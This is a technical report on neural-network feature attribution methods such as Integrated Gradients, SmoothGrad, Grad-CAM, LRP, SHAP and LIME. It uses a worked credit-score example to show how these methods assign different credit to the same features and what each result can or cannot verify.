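# Feature attribution in neural networks: what it reveals about a model's decisions, and whether it makes them verifiable

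## What feature attribution is, and which uncertainty it is meant to reduce

Feature attribution is a set of techniques for explaining single outputs of a machine-learning model. A feature is one part of the model's input, such as a pixel in an image, a word in a text, or the income on a loan application. An attribution method takes a trained model and one input, and returns a number for each feature that is supposed to measure how much that feature contributed to the output. For images, software usually displays these numbers as a heatmap over the pixels, called a saliency map. A radiologist might receive a cancer score for an X-ray with a map highlighting the pixels that supposedly contributed most to the score.

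Researchers have proposed dozens of feature attribution methods over the last decade (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME are among the best known. People want them mostly for neural networks, because those who build a network cannot work out its rule by inspecting its parts.

### Why a network has no feature weights

A neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers into an output, layer by layer. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, commonly the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The unit outputs feed the next layer. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs are close to the right answers. Large networks have millions or billions of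 these units. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, call the learned parameters "virtually incomprehensible for humans".

The word "weight" is misleading here because it suggests the simple meaning it has in a linear model. A linear model computes w1·x1 + w2·x2 + …, so the weight w1 is the amount by which the output rises when x1 rises by one unit, whatever the values of x1 and the other features. The product w1·x1 is that feature's contribution to a particular output, and the contributions add up to the whole output. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) treats the weights as the natural attribution for a linear model overall and the products as the natural attribution for one prediction. According to *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), practitioners regularly read the weights this way to debug their models.

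One hidden unit is enough to break this. Let the unit compute h = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), and let the network's output be 1 − h. For inputs of zero or more, this works out to

f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2).

The output is the sum of the two features, capped at 1. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used this function in a diagram in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* to show how several methods fail. f can be thought of as a bank's credit score, with x1 as income and x2 as savings, each scaled so that a value of 1 is enough by itself for the maximum score.

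In this network the weight on income is −1, although more income never lowers the score. The weight could also be −2. A unit computing ReLU(2 − 2·x1 − 2·x2), with its output halved before the subtraction, gives every applicant the same score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that two sets of parameters can produce the same function, and that training may end at either. A number calculated from the weights can therefore change without any change in the function.

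A more serious problem is that the effect of income now depends on savings, so no single number can fully describe it. Raising income from 0 to 1 raises the score from 0 to 1 for an applicant with no savings, but doesn't change the score for an applicant with savings of 1.

### How much did income matter?

Now take the applicant at (3, 1), with an income of 3, savings of 1 and a score of 1. Setting income to zero leaves the score at f(0, 1) = 1, so income seems to have contributed nothing. Setting only savings to zero gives f(3, 0) = 1, so savings seem to have contributed nothing either. But setting both to zero lowers the score to 0, so together the two features account for the entire score. Testing small changes in either feature doesn't reveal their contribution, because the function is flat around (3, 1).

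Income could also get full credit, because it was enough for the full score on its own. But so were savings, and giving both full credit makes the credits add up to 2 for a score of 1. Dividing the score in proportion to the amounts gives income three quarters, while splitting it evenly, since either feature would have been enough, gives income half. All four answers (nothing, everything, three quarters and a half) rest on correct arithmetic about a one-line function. Studying the network further will not settle the choice between them, because there is nothing left to find out about it. For a similar function, min(x1, x2), Sundararajan and colleagues compare two methods that divide the credit differently and grant that it "seems somewhat subjective" to prefer one result.

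Setting an input to zero is also a choice, because an attribution compares the actual input with some other input, called the baseline. For a function F, an input x and a baseline x′, Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as a vector (a1, …, an) in which ai is the contribution of xi to F(x), relative to x′. They argue that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For images, they suggest an all-black picture to represent that absence. In the credit example, a baseline of (0, 0) leaves a full point of score to explain. If the baseline is instead an applicant at (1, 0), who already has the full score, there is no change in the score to divide up.

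Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey of the field that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that a heatmap has meaning only relative to those assumptions. Attributions aren't arbitrary, because the baseline and the rule for dividing credit determine them once someone has fixed both. But the question "how much did x1 matter?" is incomplete unless it specifies that baseline and rule.

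### Three things called uncertainty

The credit function's rule is given, so a reader can work out anything about it, but people want attributions for a real network because they don't know its rule. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute its exact output for any single input, but there are too many possible inputs to compute them all. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels can take 2^10,000 forms, a number more than three thousand digits long. In this report, algorithmic uncertainty means not knowing what rule a model follows, and so not knowing how it will behave on inputs that nobody has tried.

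The term has no settled definition. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, use it to mean that equally good models can disagree about the same person. They built two models of similar accuracy for a selective US university, and the two put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Knowing both models' rules perfectly would not solve this problem, because the choice of which model to deploy is arbitrary. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), algorithmic uncertainty is randomness in an agent's own computations, such as a random draw that decides which action to explore.

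Knowing which function a model computes does not settle whether a particular prediction is right. The credit function is completely known, for example, but nobody can tell from it whether the applicant at (3, 1) will repay. In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) argue that understanding a model's behavior may not be enough to judge whether the model is wrong or lacks the knowledge for its task. They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about predictions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the thing predicted, such as an unreliable medical test, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to know which function fits the world, and therefore which one the network should compute. It is easily confused with algorithmic uncertainty, which is about the function the network already computes.

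The remedies differ too. To find out how far to trust a model's stated probabilities, we can check its calibration. Of all the patients to whom it gives an 85% chance of diabetes, about 85% should turn out to have it. This check needs only predictions and outcomes, so it works even on a model nobody understands. But Bhatt and colleagues note that a model can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative about individual patients, as when it gives everyone the overall rate in the population. In *How to Manage Output Uncertainty*, Zhang and Hußmann (2021) think that the actual problem for end users is this doubt about outputs, and that opacity only contributes to it.

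A user can feel less doubt even when neither of these changes. Liu's *In AI We Trust?* studies the reduction of users' uncertainty as an effect of transparency in its own right. In MIT News' *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want*, MIT computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi warns that explanations make both experts and laypeople overconfident in a system's advice. *Understanding Uncertainties In Explainable AI*, a literature review, sorts the field's uncertainties into those of the data, the model, the explanation method and the human, and finds that researchers largely examine them in isolation. So users who report feeling surer after seeing a heatmap may or may not know more about the model.

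### Four claims an attribution may have to support

An attribution is a list of numbers, and a list of numbers is neither true nor false. People put it to work by drawing a claim from it. Four kinds of claim come up again and again:

1. The model used this feature here.
2. The model does not use that feature at all.
3. Changing this feature would move the output in a given direction.
4. This decision can be relied on.

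They correspond to things people want to know. Beaudouin and colleagues list questions that a useful explanation of a single decision might answer, including what the main factors were and whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, add the hope that attributions can verify that gender or race do not influence a model's decisions. Later sections test each claim. Here we consider what would make each one true.

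Of the four, the claim that the model "used" a feature is the least well defined, although it sounds the simplest. The applicant at (3, 1) already shows one difficulty. Haufe and colleagues show another, which arises even in a linear model. Suppose a model must predict Y from two measurements, X1 = Y − X2 and X2, where X2 is unrelated to Y. The best linear model adds the two, which cancels X2 and recovers Y exactly. Both features get a weight of 1, although X2 alone carries no information about Y and the model's output is statistically independent of it. The model uses X2 in the sense that it needs X2 to recover Y from X1, but someone looking at the weights could easily conclude, wrongly, that X2 predicts Y. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. For example, suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good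 model may need age to correct the reading. A doctor who saw a large score on age might then wrongly suspect the model of treating old age itself as a sign of the disease.

An attribution of the kind described so far covers only one input, so it cannot establish that a model never uses a feature. At (3, 1), the slope with respect to income is zero and removing income does not change the score. But at (0.2, 0.3), extra income raises the score, and this one counterexample refutes the claim that the model never uses income.

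Claims about direction are easier to check, since anyone with access to the model can change the feature and run the model again. However, changing an input can have a different effect from changing the quantity it represents. In the contaminated measurement above, entering a larger X2 while leaving X1 alone raises the output by the same amount. If X2 rises in the world, X1 falls with it and the output doesn't change. Similarly, a change that improves a rejected borrower's score does not necessarily improve the chance of repayment. Sarpong and Commey count confusing attributions with causal effects as one of the major sources of misinterpretation where the stakes are high.

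Relying on a prediction requires the most, because the prediction has to be right in this case, and that depends on the world as well as the model. Haufe and colleagues describe the usual inference, in which a radiologist would probably trust a cancer diagnosis if told that it was based on a patch of tissue the radiologist also considers cancerous. That inference depends on the claim that the model used the patch being both clear and true. Even then, it doesn't account for how the model weighed what was in the patch.

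### The promise of verification

Researchers have long offered attribution as a way to check models as well as describe them. In *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Samek and Müller (2019) argued that a lack of transparency reduces both trust in an AI system's decisions and their verifiability, and that explanations can restore both. They worried about systems that get the right answer for the wrong reason and fail outside the test data. In their view, when an AI system makes the decision itself, people must be able to follow its reasoning to verify that it solves the problem robustly and safely. They argued that, in the extreme case, an explanation can expose a fault from a single test image, while ordinary accuracy testing needs a large set. They also mentioned certifying models as a use, but left the details to future work.

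In the same passage, Samek and Müller also observed that explanations usually "make us feel better" even when we can't use them to verify the decision, as with a patient who has no medical training. They counted this as a benefit because it draws people into decisions about their own lives. Such explanations reduce the doubt people feel without reducing algorithmic uncertainty, but Samek and Müller discussed this benefit under the same heading as verification.

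To tell the two apart, verification needs a stricter meaning than following someone's reasoning. A model is verifiable in some respect if there is a check that accepts or rejects a stated claim about it, with a known chance of error. "The score never falls when income rises" is such a claim, and one line of algebra proves it for the credit function. A heatmap by itself is not such a claim. Someone has to say which claim it supports and what observation would count against it. Yilun Zhou, also at MIT, points out in the MIT News piece that knowing whether an explanation is correct would require comparing it with the model, but the user wanted the explanation because the model's workings are unknown. One can still change the inputs and observe the outputs, as most practical tests of attribution methods do in some form.

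Six years after the promise, in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), Dreyer, Berend, Samek and colleagues contrasted AI models with aeroplanes, in which engineers understand the role of every component. They wrote that the inner workings of AI models "remain largely opaque, hindering verifiability and undermining trust", and proposed examining the components inside the network.

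## Computing attributions from a network's gradients

A feature's slope is the rate at which the network's output changes as that feature changes and the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of all the features' slopes at a particular input. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute it with backpropagation, the algorithm developers use to train networks. Backpropagation produces the whole gradient in one backward pass through the layers, even for an image with a hundred thousand pixels, so the gradient is the starting point that takes the least computation.

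### The plain gradient

Suppose a classifier computes a score S_c(x) for each class c. The plain gradient map for that class is

M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x)/∂x.

To draw a saliency map, the user picks a class, runs the image through the network to get that class's score, and then runs one backward pass. This gives three slopes per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, and users commonly keep the largest absolute value. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a local linear approximation, meaning that close to this input the network behaves like a linear model with the slopes as its weights. For the credit function min(1, x1 + x2) at (0.2, 0.3), the gradient is (1, 1), so 0.1 more income adds 0.1 to the score.

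At (3, 1) the gradient is (0, 0) because the score has levelled off at its maximum, which is called saturation. The zeros are the correct slopes, but they don't measure how much each input contributed to the score.

Gradient maps of images are also noisy, with bright pixels scattered over places that look irrelevant. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, looked for a cause by gradually altering a picture, keeping the changes too small for a person to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel changed sharply. A gradient is exact for the picture it was computed on, but may not hold even for a nearly identical one.

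The sign of a slope is also easy to misread. A positive slope means that brightening the pixel would raise the score. Smilkov and colleagues note that a white ball on a dark background would have positive slopes and a dark ball on a bright background negative ones, although both are evidence for "ball". They got clearer maps for images of everyday objects by using absolute values, which discards the direction of the effect.

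### Gradient times input

For a network, the counterpart of the linear model's product of weight and value is

a_i = x_i · ∂f(x)/∂x_i.

At (0.2, 0.3) this gives (0.2, 0.3), which adds up to the score of 0.5 because the credit function is linear from (0, 0) to that applicant. At (3, 1) it gives (0, 0) again, because multiplying a zero slope by the input still gives zero.

Multiplying each slope by the pixel's value creates its own blind spot. If black has the value 0, a black pixel scores 0 whatever its slope, so the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Maps made this way look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself, because an edge in the image produces an edge in the product even where the slopes have none.

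### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad treats the noise by averaging. The user makes n copies of the input, adds random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and takes the mean:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) · Σ M_c(x + ε_k), with each ε_k drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10–20% of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. Sarpong and Commey identify the average as the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at x is the mean of the original model's outputs around x. This holds only if the slopes keep their signs, because an average of absolute slopes is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

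Averaging gradients over a small neighbourhood does not fix saturation. If we add noise with σ = 0.6 (20% of a range from 0 to 3) to the applicant at (3, 1), a noisy copy has a nonzero gradient only if income and savings together fall from 4 to below 1. This happens about once in 5,000 draws, so the average gradient over fifty copies will almost certainly be (0, 0).

The noisy copies can also fall outside the range of valid inputs, for example with pixels darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats these samples as a source of noise that SmoothGrad itself adds to the map. In a simple experiment in that paper, the probability of such samples was as high as 12.6%.

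Smilkov and colleagues had no correct map to test whether SmoothGrad's smoother maps were closer to what the network does. They judged by eye instead, looking at 200 images to see whether the highlights fell on the object and not the background. They conceded that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map might be central to the network's decision. If they are, smoothing removes accurate information while making the map more convincing. The paper's evidence for SmoothGrad therefore mostly shows that people find its maps easier to accept.

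### Integrated Gradients

The remedy for saturation is to stop relying on slopes at or near the input. Integrated Gradients starts at a baseline x′, moves in a straight line to the input x, and accumulates the slopes along the way. For feature i,

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the feature's average slope along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature travels.

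For the applicant at (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the line passes through the points (3α, α), and the score along it is min(1, 4α). The score's slope with respect to each feature is 1 until α reaches 1/4, where the score hits its cap, and 0 after that. The average slope is therefore 1/4 for each feature. Multiplying it by each feature's change from the baseline gives attributions of 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 for income and 1 × 1/4 = 0.25 for savings. They add up to 1, the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's.

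Software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise developers to check that the attributions add up to the output difference, and to use more points if they don't. For the credit function, for example, 20 points give attributions of (0.6, 0.2) if the slope at the cap is counted as zero. These add up to 0.8 instead of 1. With 100 points, the sum is 0.96.

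If the baseline is instead (0, 1), an applicant with the same savings and no income, savings get an attribution of 0 because they don't change between the baseline and the applicant. Income rises from 0 to 3, but savings alone are enough for the maximum score, so the slope with respect to income is zero all the way and income gets 0 too. Both attributions are now 0, although the model and the applicant are the same as before. They still sum to the difference in score, which is 0 because the two applicants have the same score.

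Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-black baseline for images, which usually has a score near zero and tends to give clean edges. Sarpong and Commey call a zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and suggest a blurred or average picture, partly because black pixels are features too. A black pixel has the same value in the input as in a black baseline, so its attribution is zero, and the black ball disappears from this map just as it does from gradient times input. Sarpong and Commey also report that zero and average baselines can give opposite signs to most features of the same input. Another option, Expected Gradients, averages the attributions over many baselines drawn from the training data, so the result depends on which data supplied the baselines rather than on one arbitrary picture.

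### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues chose this method by listing axioms, or properties that an attribution method should have. They used axioms because they could not find an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the input. Their argument relies mainly on three axioms.

*Completeness* requires the attributions to add up to F(x) − F(x′). Integrated Gradients has this property by the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the rate of change along a line gives the total change between its ends. Completeness puts the attributions in the same unit as the network's output, so they can be reported as shares of a score. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active, Sundararajan and colleagues could report that bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of one score and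 all other pairs for −3%.

*Sensitivity* has two parts. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. If the function does not depend on a feature, its attribution must be zero. The plain gradient fails the first part wherever the output has saturated.

*Implementation invariance* requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions. Without this property, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains, attributions may carry information about the architecture. The two versions of the credit function, with hidden weights of −1 and −2, have identical slopes, so Integrated Gradients gives them the same attributions.

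These axioms allow more than one attribution. If the path from (0, 0) to (3, 1) raises income first and then savings, income gets the full point and savings get nothing. Raising savings first reverses the result. Both paths satisfy all three axioms, and so does the straight line, which gives (0.75, 0.25). Sundararajan and colleagues choose the straight line because it is the only path that always gives equal credit to two interchangeable features with equal values. But the applicant's income and savings are not equal, so this requirement doesn't determine the split here. Shapley values, which average over all the orders in which features can change, also satisfy the three axioms but give (0.5, 0.5).

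Sensitivity requires that unused features get zero attribution, but features the network uses can get zero too, as income does with the baseline (0, 1). This also happens when a feature first raises the output along the path and then lowers it by the same amount.

The axioms don't determine the baseline either. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that someone could slightly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. The altered picture would meet the requirement that a baseline score near zero, but using it as the baseline would add artifacts to the attribution map. They write that the axiomatic approach rules out artifacts of the attribution method, but it rules out only those the axioms describe, which don't include the effects of a poor baseline. Wang and colleagues are more cautious, calling the axioms necessary and desirable but possibly not sufficient for a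 meaningful explanation.

### Grad-CAM

Pixels are often too fine a unit for a person to read. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, scores regions instead. It applies to convolutional networks, whose early layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each position. The method has five steps:

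1. Run the image forward and keep the feature maps A^k of the last convolutional layer.
2. Run the backward pass from the class score y_c to that layer, which gives a slope for every position in every feature map.
3. Average the slopes over the positions of each map to get one weight per map: α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂y_c/∂A^k_ij, where Z is the number of positions.
4. Add up the maps with these weights and set negative totals to zero: L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k).
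5. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image.

A position gets a high number when filters that on average favour the class responded strongly there. In VGG, a standard image network, the grid is 14 by 14, so the heatmap is just 196 numbers enlarged to cover the whole picture, and the enlargement produces its smooth outlines.

The averaging in the third step can make the heatmap highlight the wrong positions. For example, suppose a feature map has two positions, each with a response of 1, and the slope is 2 at the left position and 0 at the right. The class score is then 2, all of it from the left, but Grad-CAM averages the slopes to 1 and scores both positions 1. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) proposed multiplying each response by its own slope before adding, which gives the correct scores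 of 2 and 0. They proved that HiResCAM highlights only positions that raised the score, provided the network has a single fully connected layer after its convolutions. If the network averages each feature map before that layer, all positions in a map have the same slope and the two methods agree.

The error also occurs in trained networks. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) took a VGG-like network and permanently set to zero the weights connecting the lower nine rows of its last feature maps to the rest of the network, so that the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. The trained network still had the right label among its top five guesses 87% of the time. Grad-CAM nevertheless gave positive scores to objects in the disconnected part. This is unusually clear evidence that Grad-CAM can highlight regions a model did not use, because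 the network was built so that it could not use them.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards through the network, but it divides up the output score instead of computing slopes. It assigns the whole score to the output unit as "relevance". Each unit j then passes its relevance R_j down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

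R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) · R_j, with z_ij = x_i · w_ij.

Here x_i is the value of the lower unit and w_ij is the weight on its connection to unit j. The procedure repeats until the relevance reaches the features. Under this basic rule, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so a feature's relevance is its share of the score. It doesn't measure how the score would change if the feature changed.

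Relevance scores can become very large when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.99 to a unit, their sum is 0.01, and a relevance of 1 splits into 500 and −499. The ε-rule, a common variant, adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent this. The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. Practitioners often use different rules in different layers, so the name LRP alone does not specify which computation was used.

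Sundararajan and colleagues also showed that LRP can violate implementation invariance. Their two networks compute the same function:

- Network A: ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Both networks output 1 at (3, 1). In network A, the last unit receives 3 from x1 and −1 from x2, so the basic rule divides the output into 1.5 and −0.5. Network B subtracts the constant earlier, so its last unit receives 2 and −1, and the rule assigns those same values as the shares. Both pairs add up to 1. Integrated Gradients with the baseline (0, 0) gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks.

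Sarpong and Commey judge LRP less harshly, accepting that it is implementation-invariant under standard rules in networks without added constants. The two positions are compatible because the counterexample depends on where the constant 1 enters the network. In a ReLU network with no constants, the ε-rule with a negligible ε gives the same result as gradient times input. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so the gradient does not change along the line from zero to the input, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also gives the same result. Disagreements among these three methods on an ordinary ReLU network therefore come from its constants.

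The credit network is an extreme case because at (3, 1) its hidden unit is off and its output of 1 comes entirely from a constant. The basic rule requires dividing zero by zero, and the ε-rule gives both features 0, so none of the one-point score is attributed to them.

### Which output to attribute

All these methods explain a single number, and a classifier offers several. It first computes a raw score o_c for each class, also called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into probabilities:

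p_c = exp(o_c) / Σ_k exp(o_k).

A feature can raise a class's raw score and still lower the class's probability, because the probability also depends on the raw scores of the other classes. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues call such a feature a "weak positive contributor" in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026).

A feature's contribution can be positive when measured in raw score and negative when measured in probability. For example, a network might read a handwritten digit and choose between 7 and 1. Without the digit's long stroke, both raw scores are 0 and both probabilities are 50%. The stroke adds 1 to the raw score for 7 and 2 to the raw score for 1, so the probability of 7 falls to e¹/(e¹ + e²), or about 27%. The stroke's contribution to 7 is therefore +1 in raw score and −23 percentage points in probability, and both figures are correct.

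Cai and colleagues give the general condition. Write ξ_c for the amount a feature adds to the raw score of class c. The feature raises the raw score of class y but lowers its probability when

1 < exp(ξ_y) < E[exp(ξ_c)],

where the average E runs over the other classes, weighted by their relative probabilities without the feature. In the example, e¹ ≈ 2.7 is less than e² ≈ 7.4. The condition concerns the model's own behaviour, so it applies whichever attribution method someone uses. It also means that negative scores on the object itself are not necessarily a sign of a bad method. In an example from Cai and colleagues, Integrated Gradients gives negative scores to the part of a 7 that by itself would look like a 1.

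Probabilities also saturate, so a plain gradient map of a class's probability nearly vanishes when the network is most confident. With two classes and a probability of 99.9%, the slope of the probability with respect to the class's raw score is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. Raw scores avoid this problem, and Selvaraju and colleagues use them for Grad-CAM. But a feature that adds 5 to every class's raw score gets a large positive attribution for each class without changing any probability.

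The choice of which output to attribute should depend on the question. The probability is the right target to explain what changed the confidence that users see, and the raw score is the right target to explain what added to the evidence for one class. To explain why the network favoured 7 over 1, one can attribute the raw score for 7 minus the raw score for 1. The stroke contributes 1 − 2 = −1 to this difference.

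### What to record

Two people can both run "Integrated Gradients" correctly on the same image and network and get different maps. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. Reproducing a map from the methods above requires at least the following:

| Choice | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model and input | Exact version of the weights; resizing and scaling of the input |
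| Output | The class, and whether the target is a raw score, a probability or a difference |
| Features | Pixels, colour channels or regions, and how the channels were combined |
| Baseline | The baseline itself, or the data and number of samples behind an average |
| Integrated Gradients | Path, number of points, and the gap between the sum and the output difference |
| SmoothGrad | Noise level, number of copies, random seed, signed or absolute slopes |
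| Grad-CAM | Layer, treatment of negative values, method of enlargement |
| LRP | Rule and constants for each layer |
| Display | Signed or absolute values, cap on extreme values, colour scale |

Such a record can be short. Sarpong and Commey's example for an image classifier specifies the raw score of the predicted class, per-pixel attributions, a baseline blurred with a standard deviation of 30 pixels, and a straight path with 200 points. It also gives the integration error, which was below 1% compared with a run of 2,000 points.

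Display settings, as well as the method, affect what a reader sees in an attribution map. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and Smilkov and colleagues found that a map may come out almost entirely black without a cap on these values, so they set one at the 99th percentile. Grad-CAM software usually rescales each map from 0 to 1, so the hottest region looks equally hot whether its original value was large or tiny. Saving the unscaled values with the image lets a later reader tell the difference.

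## Computing attributions by removing features

In a removal method, the user removes some features, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Unlike gradient methods, removal methods need only the model's outputs and not access to its internals, so the model can be a neural network, a set of decision trees or a service running on another company's servers. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 published methods of this kind can each be specified by how they remove features, which output they follow, and how they turn the results into one number per feature.

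### Removing one feature at a time

Occlusion is the simplest removal method. It replaces one feature with its baseline value, keeps the others as they are, and takes the drop in output as the attribution:

a_i = f(x) − f(x with x_i replaced by x′_i).

Removing features one at a time takes one run of the model per feature, plus one for the unaltered input. For images, users usually cover one patch at a time instead of one pixel.

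For the applicant at (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), occlusion gives both features an attribution of 0, because either feature alone is enough for the full score and occlusion removes only one at a time. Occlusion can also count the same credit twice. If a model multiplies its two inputs, removing either one at (1, 1) lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each feature therefore gets an attribution of 1, and the attributions add up to 2, although the output is only 1.

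### Shapley values

To credit features that work together, a method has to test them in combination. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, published a rule for this in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a group among its members. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S have their actual values and all others are removed. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in v when that feature is added, over all d! orders in which d features can be added:

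φ_i = (1/d!) · Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)].

The sum runs over all orders, and P is the set of features that come before i in each order. Many orders share the same P, and grouping them gives an equivalent formula over the sets S that don't contain i:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

For the applicant at (3, 1), v is 0 with neither feature and 1 with income alone, savings alone or both. The feature added first therefore gets the full credit of 1, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.5. The attributions are equal even though income is three times as large as savings, because either feature alone is enough to make v equal 1.

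Shapley proved that this is the only rule with these four properties: the values add up to the difference between v for the full set and v for the empty set, interchangeable features get equal values, a feature that never changes v gets zero, and the values for a sum of two games are the sums of the values for each. Researchers had already used Shapley values to explain model predictions when *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and gave a similar proof. One of the conditions in that proof is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's attribution must not fall. As Sarpong and Commey point out, these proofs determine how to divide the credit only after someone has chosen v.

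### Estimating Shapley values

An exact calculation requires v for all 2^d sets of features, which is about a million sets for 20 features. Software therefore estimates the values from a sample. One procedure samples orders:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one by one, in that order.
3. Credit each feature with the change in output when it switches.
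4. Repeat this M times and average the credits.

The estimate is right on average, and its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/M. At (3, 1), a single order gives income an attribution of either 1 or 0. With 100 orders, the estimate for income has a standard error of 0.05, and halving that error takes 400 orders.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets the values from a regression. It describes each set by a list z of ones and zeros, with a one for every feature that keeps its actual value, and fits the linear model

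g(z) = φ_0 + Σ φ_i z_i

to the outputs v(z). Every set gets the weight

π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |z|) · |z| · (d − |z|)],

where |z| is the number of ones and C(d, |z|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full set, so the fit must match those two exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression on all the sets returns the Shapley values. In practice the software uses a sample of them.

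In the credit example, the exact matches require φ_0 = 0 and φ_1 + φ_2 = 1. The two remaining sets, income alone and savings alone, both have an output of 1 and equal weight, so the best fit is 0.5 for each feature. The fitted model predicts a score of 0.5 for income alone, although the true score is 1. Shapley values always add up to the right total, but the output they predict when a single feature is removed can be far from the true output.

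### LIME

LIME also fits a linear model to the outputs on altered inputs, but gives more weight to those that stay close to the original. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, described the procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed. For images, this means graying out patches.
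3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Weight each copy z by its closeness to the input x, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Choose at most K parts, and fit a linear model g to them by minimizing Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))².

The coefficients of g are the attributions. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain one prediction of a large random forest in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining an image classifier's prediction took about ten minutes per picture.

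LIME's attributions depend on σ. Suppose that removing one of the applicant's features cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, and removing both cuts it to a sixteenth. Fitting g to the four possible combinations then gives (0.2, 0.2). If all four have the same weight, the fit gives (0.5, 0.5). As σ shrinks, both attributions approach zero. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME sets its weights by rule of thumb, so its attributions need not add up to the output difference. In the first fit, they add up to 0.4, while the applicant's score differs from the baseline's by 1.

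Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits. A model may be so nonlinear around the input that no linear model describes it faithfully, so they suggested measuring the quality of the fit and showing it to the user. The choice of parts to remove can also rule out the right explanation. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", graying out patches can't reveal the tone's influence, because the tone is everywhere in the picture.

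### Five correct answers for one applicant

| Method | Income | Savings | Question that the numbers answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | How fast does the score change when this feature changes slightly? |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | How far does the score fall if only this feature drops to zero? |
| LIME, weights of 1/4 and 1/16 | 0.2 | 0.2 | What is this feature's coefficient in the best linear fit near the applicant? |
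| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | What does this feature add on average, over both orders? |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.75 | 0.25 | How much of the score builds up through this feature if both grow from zero in proportion? |

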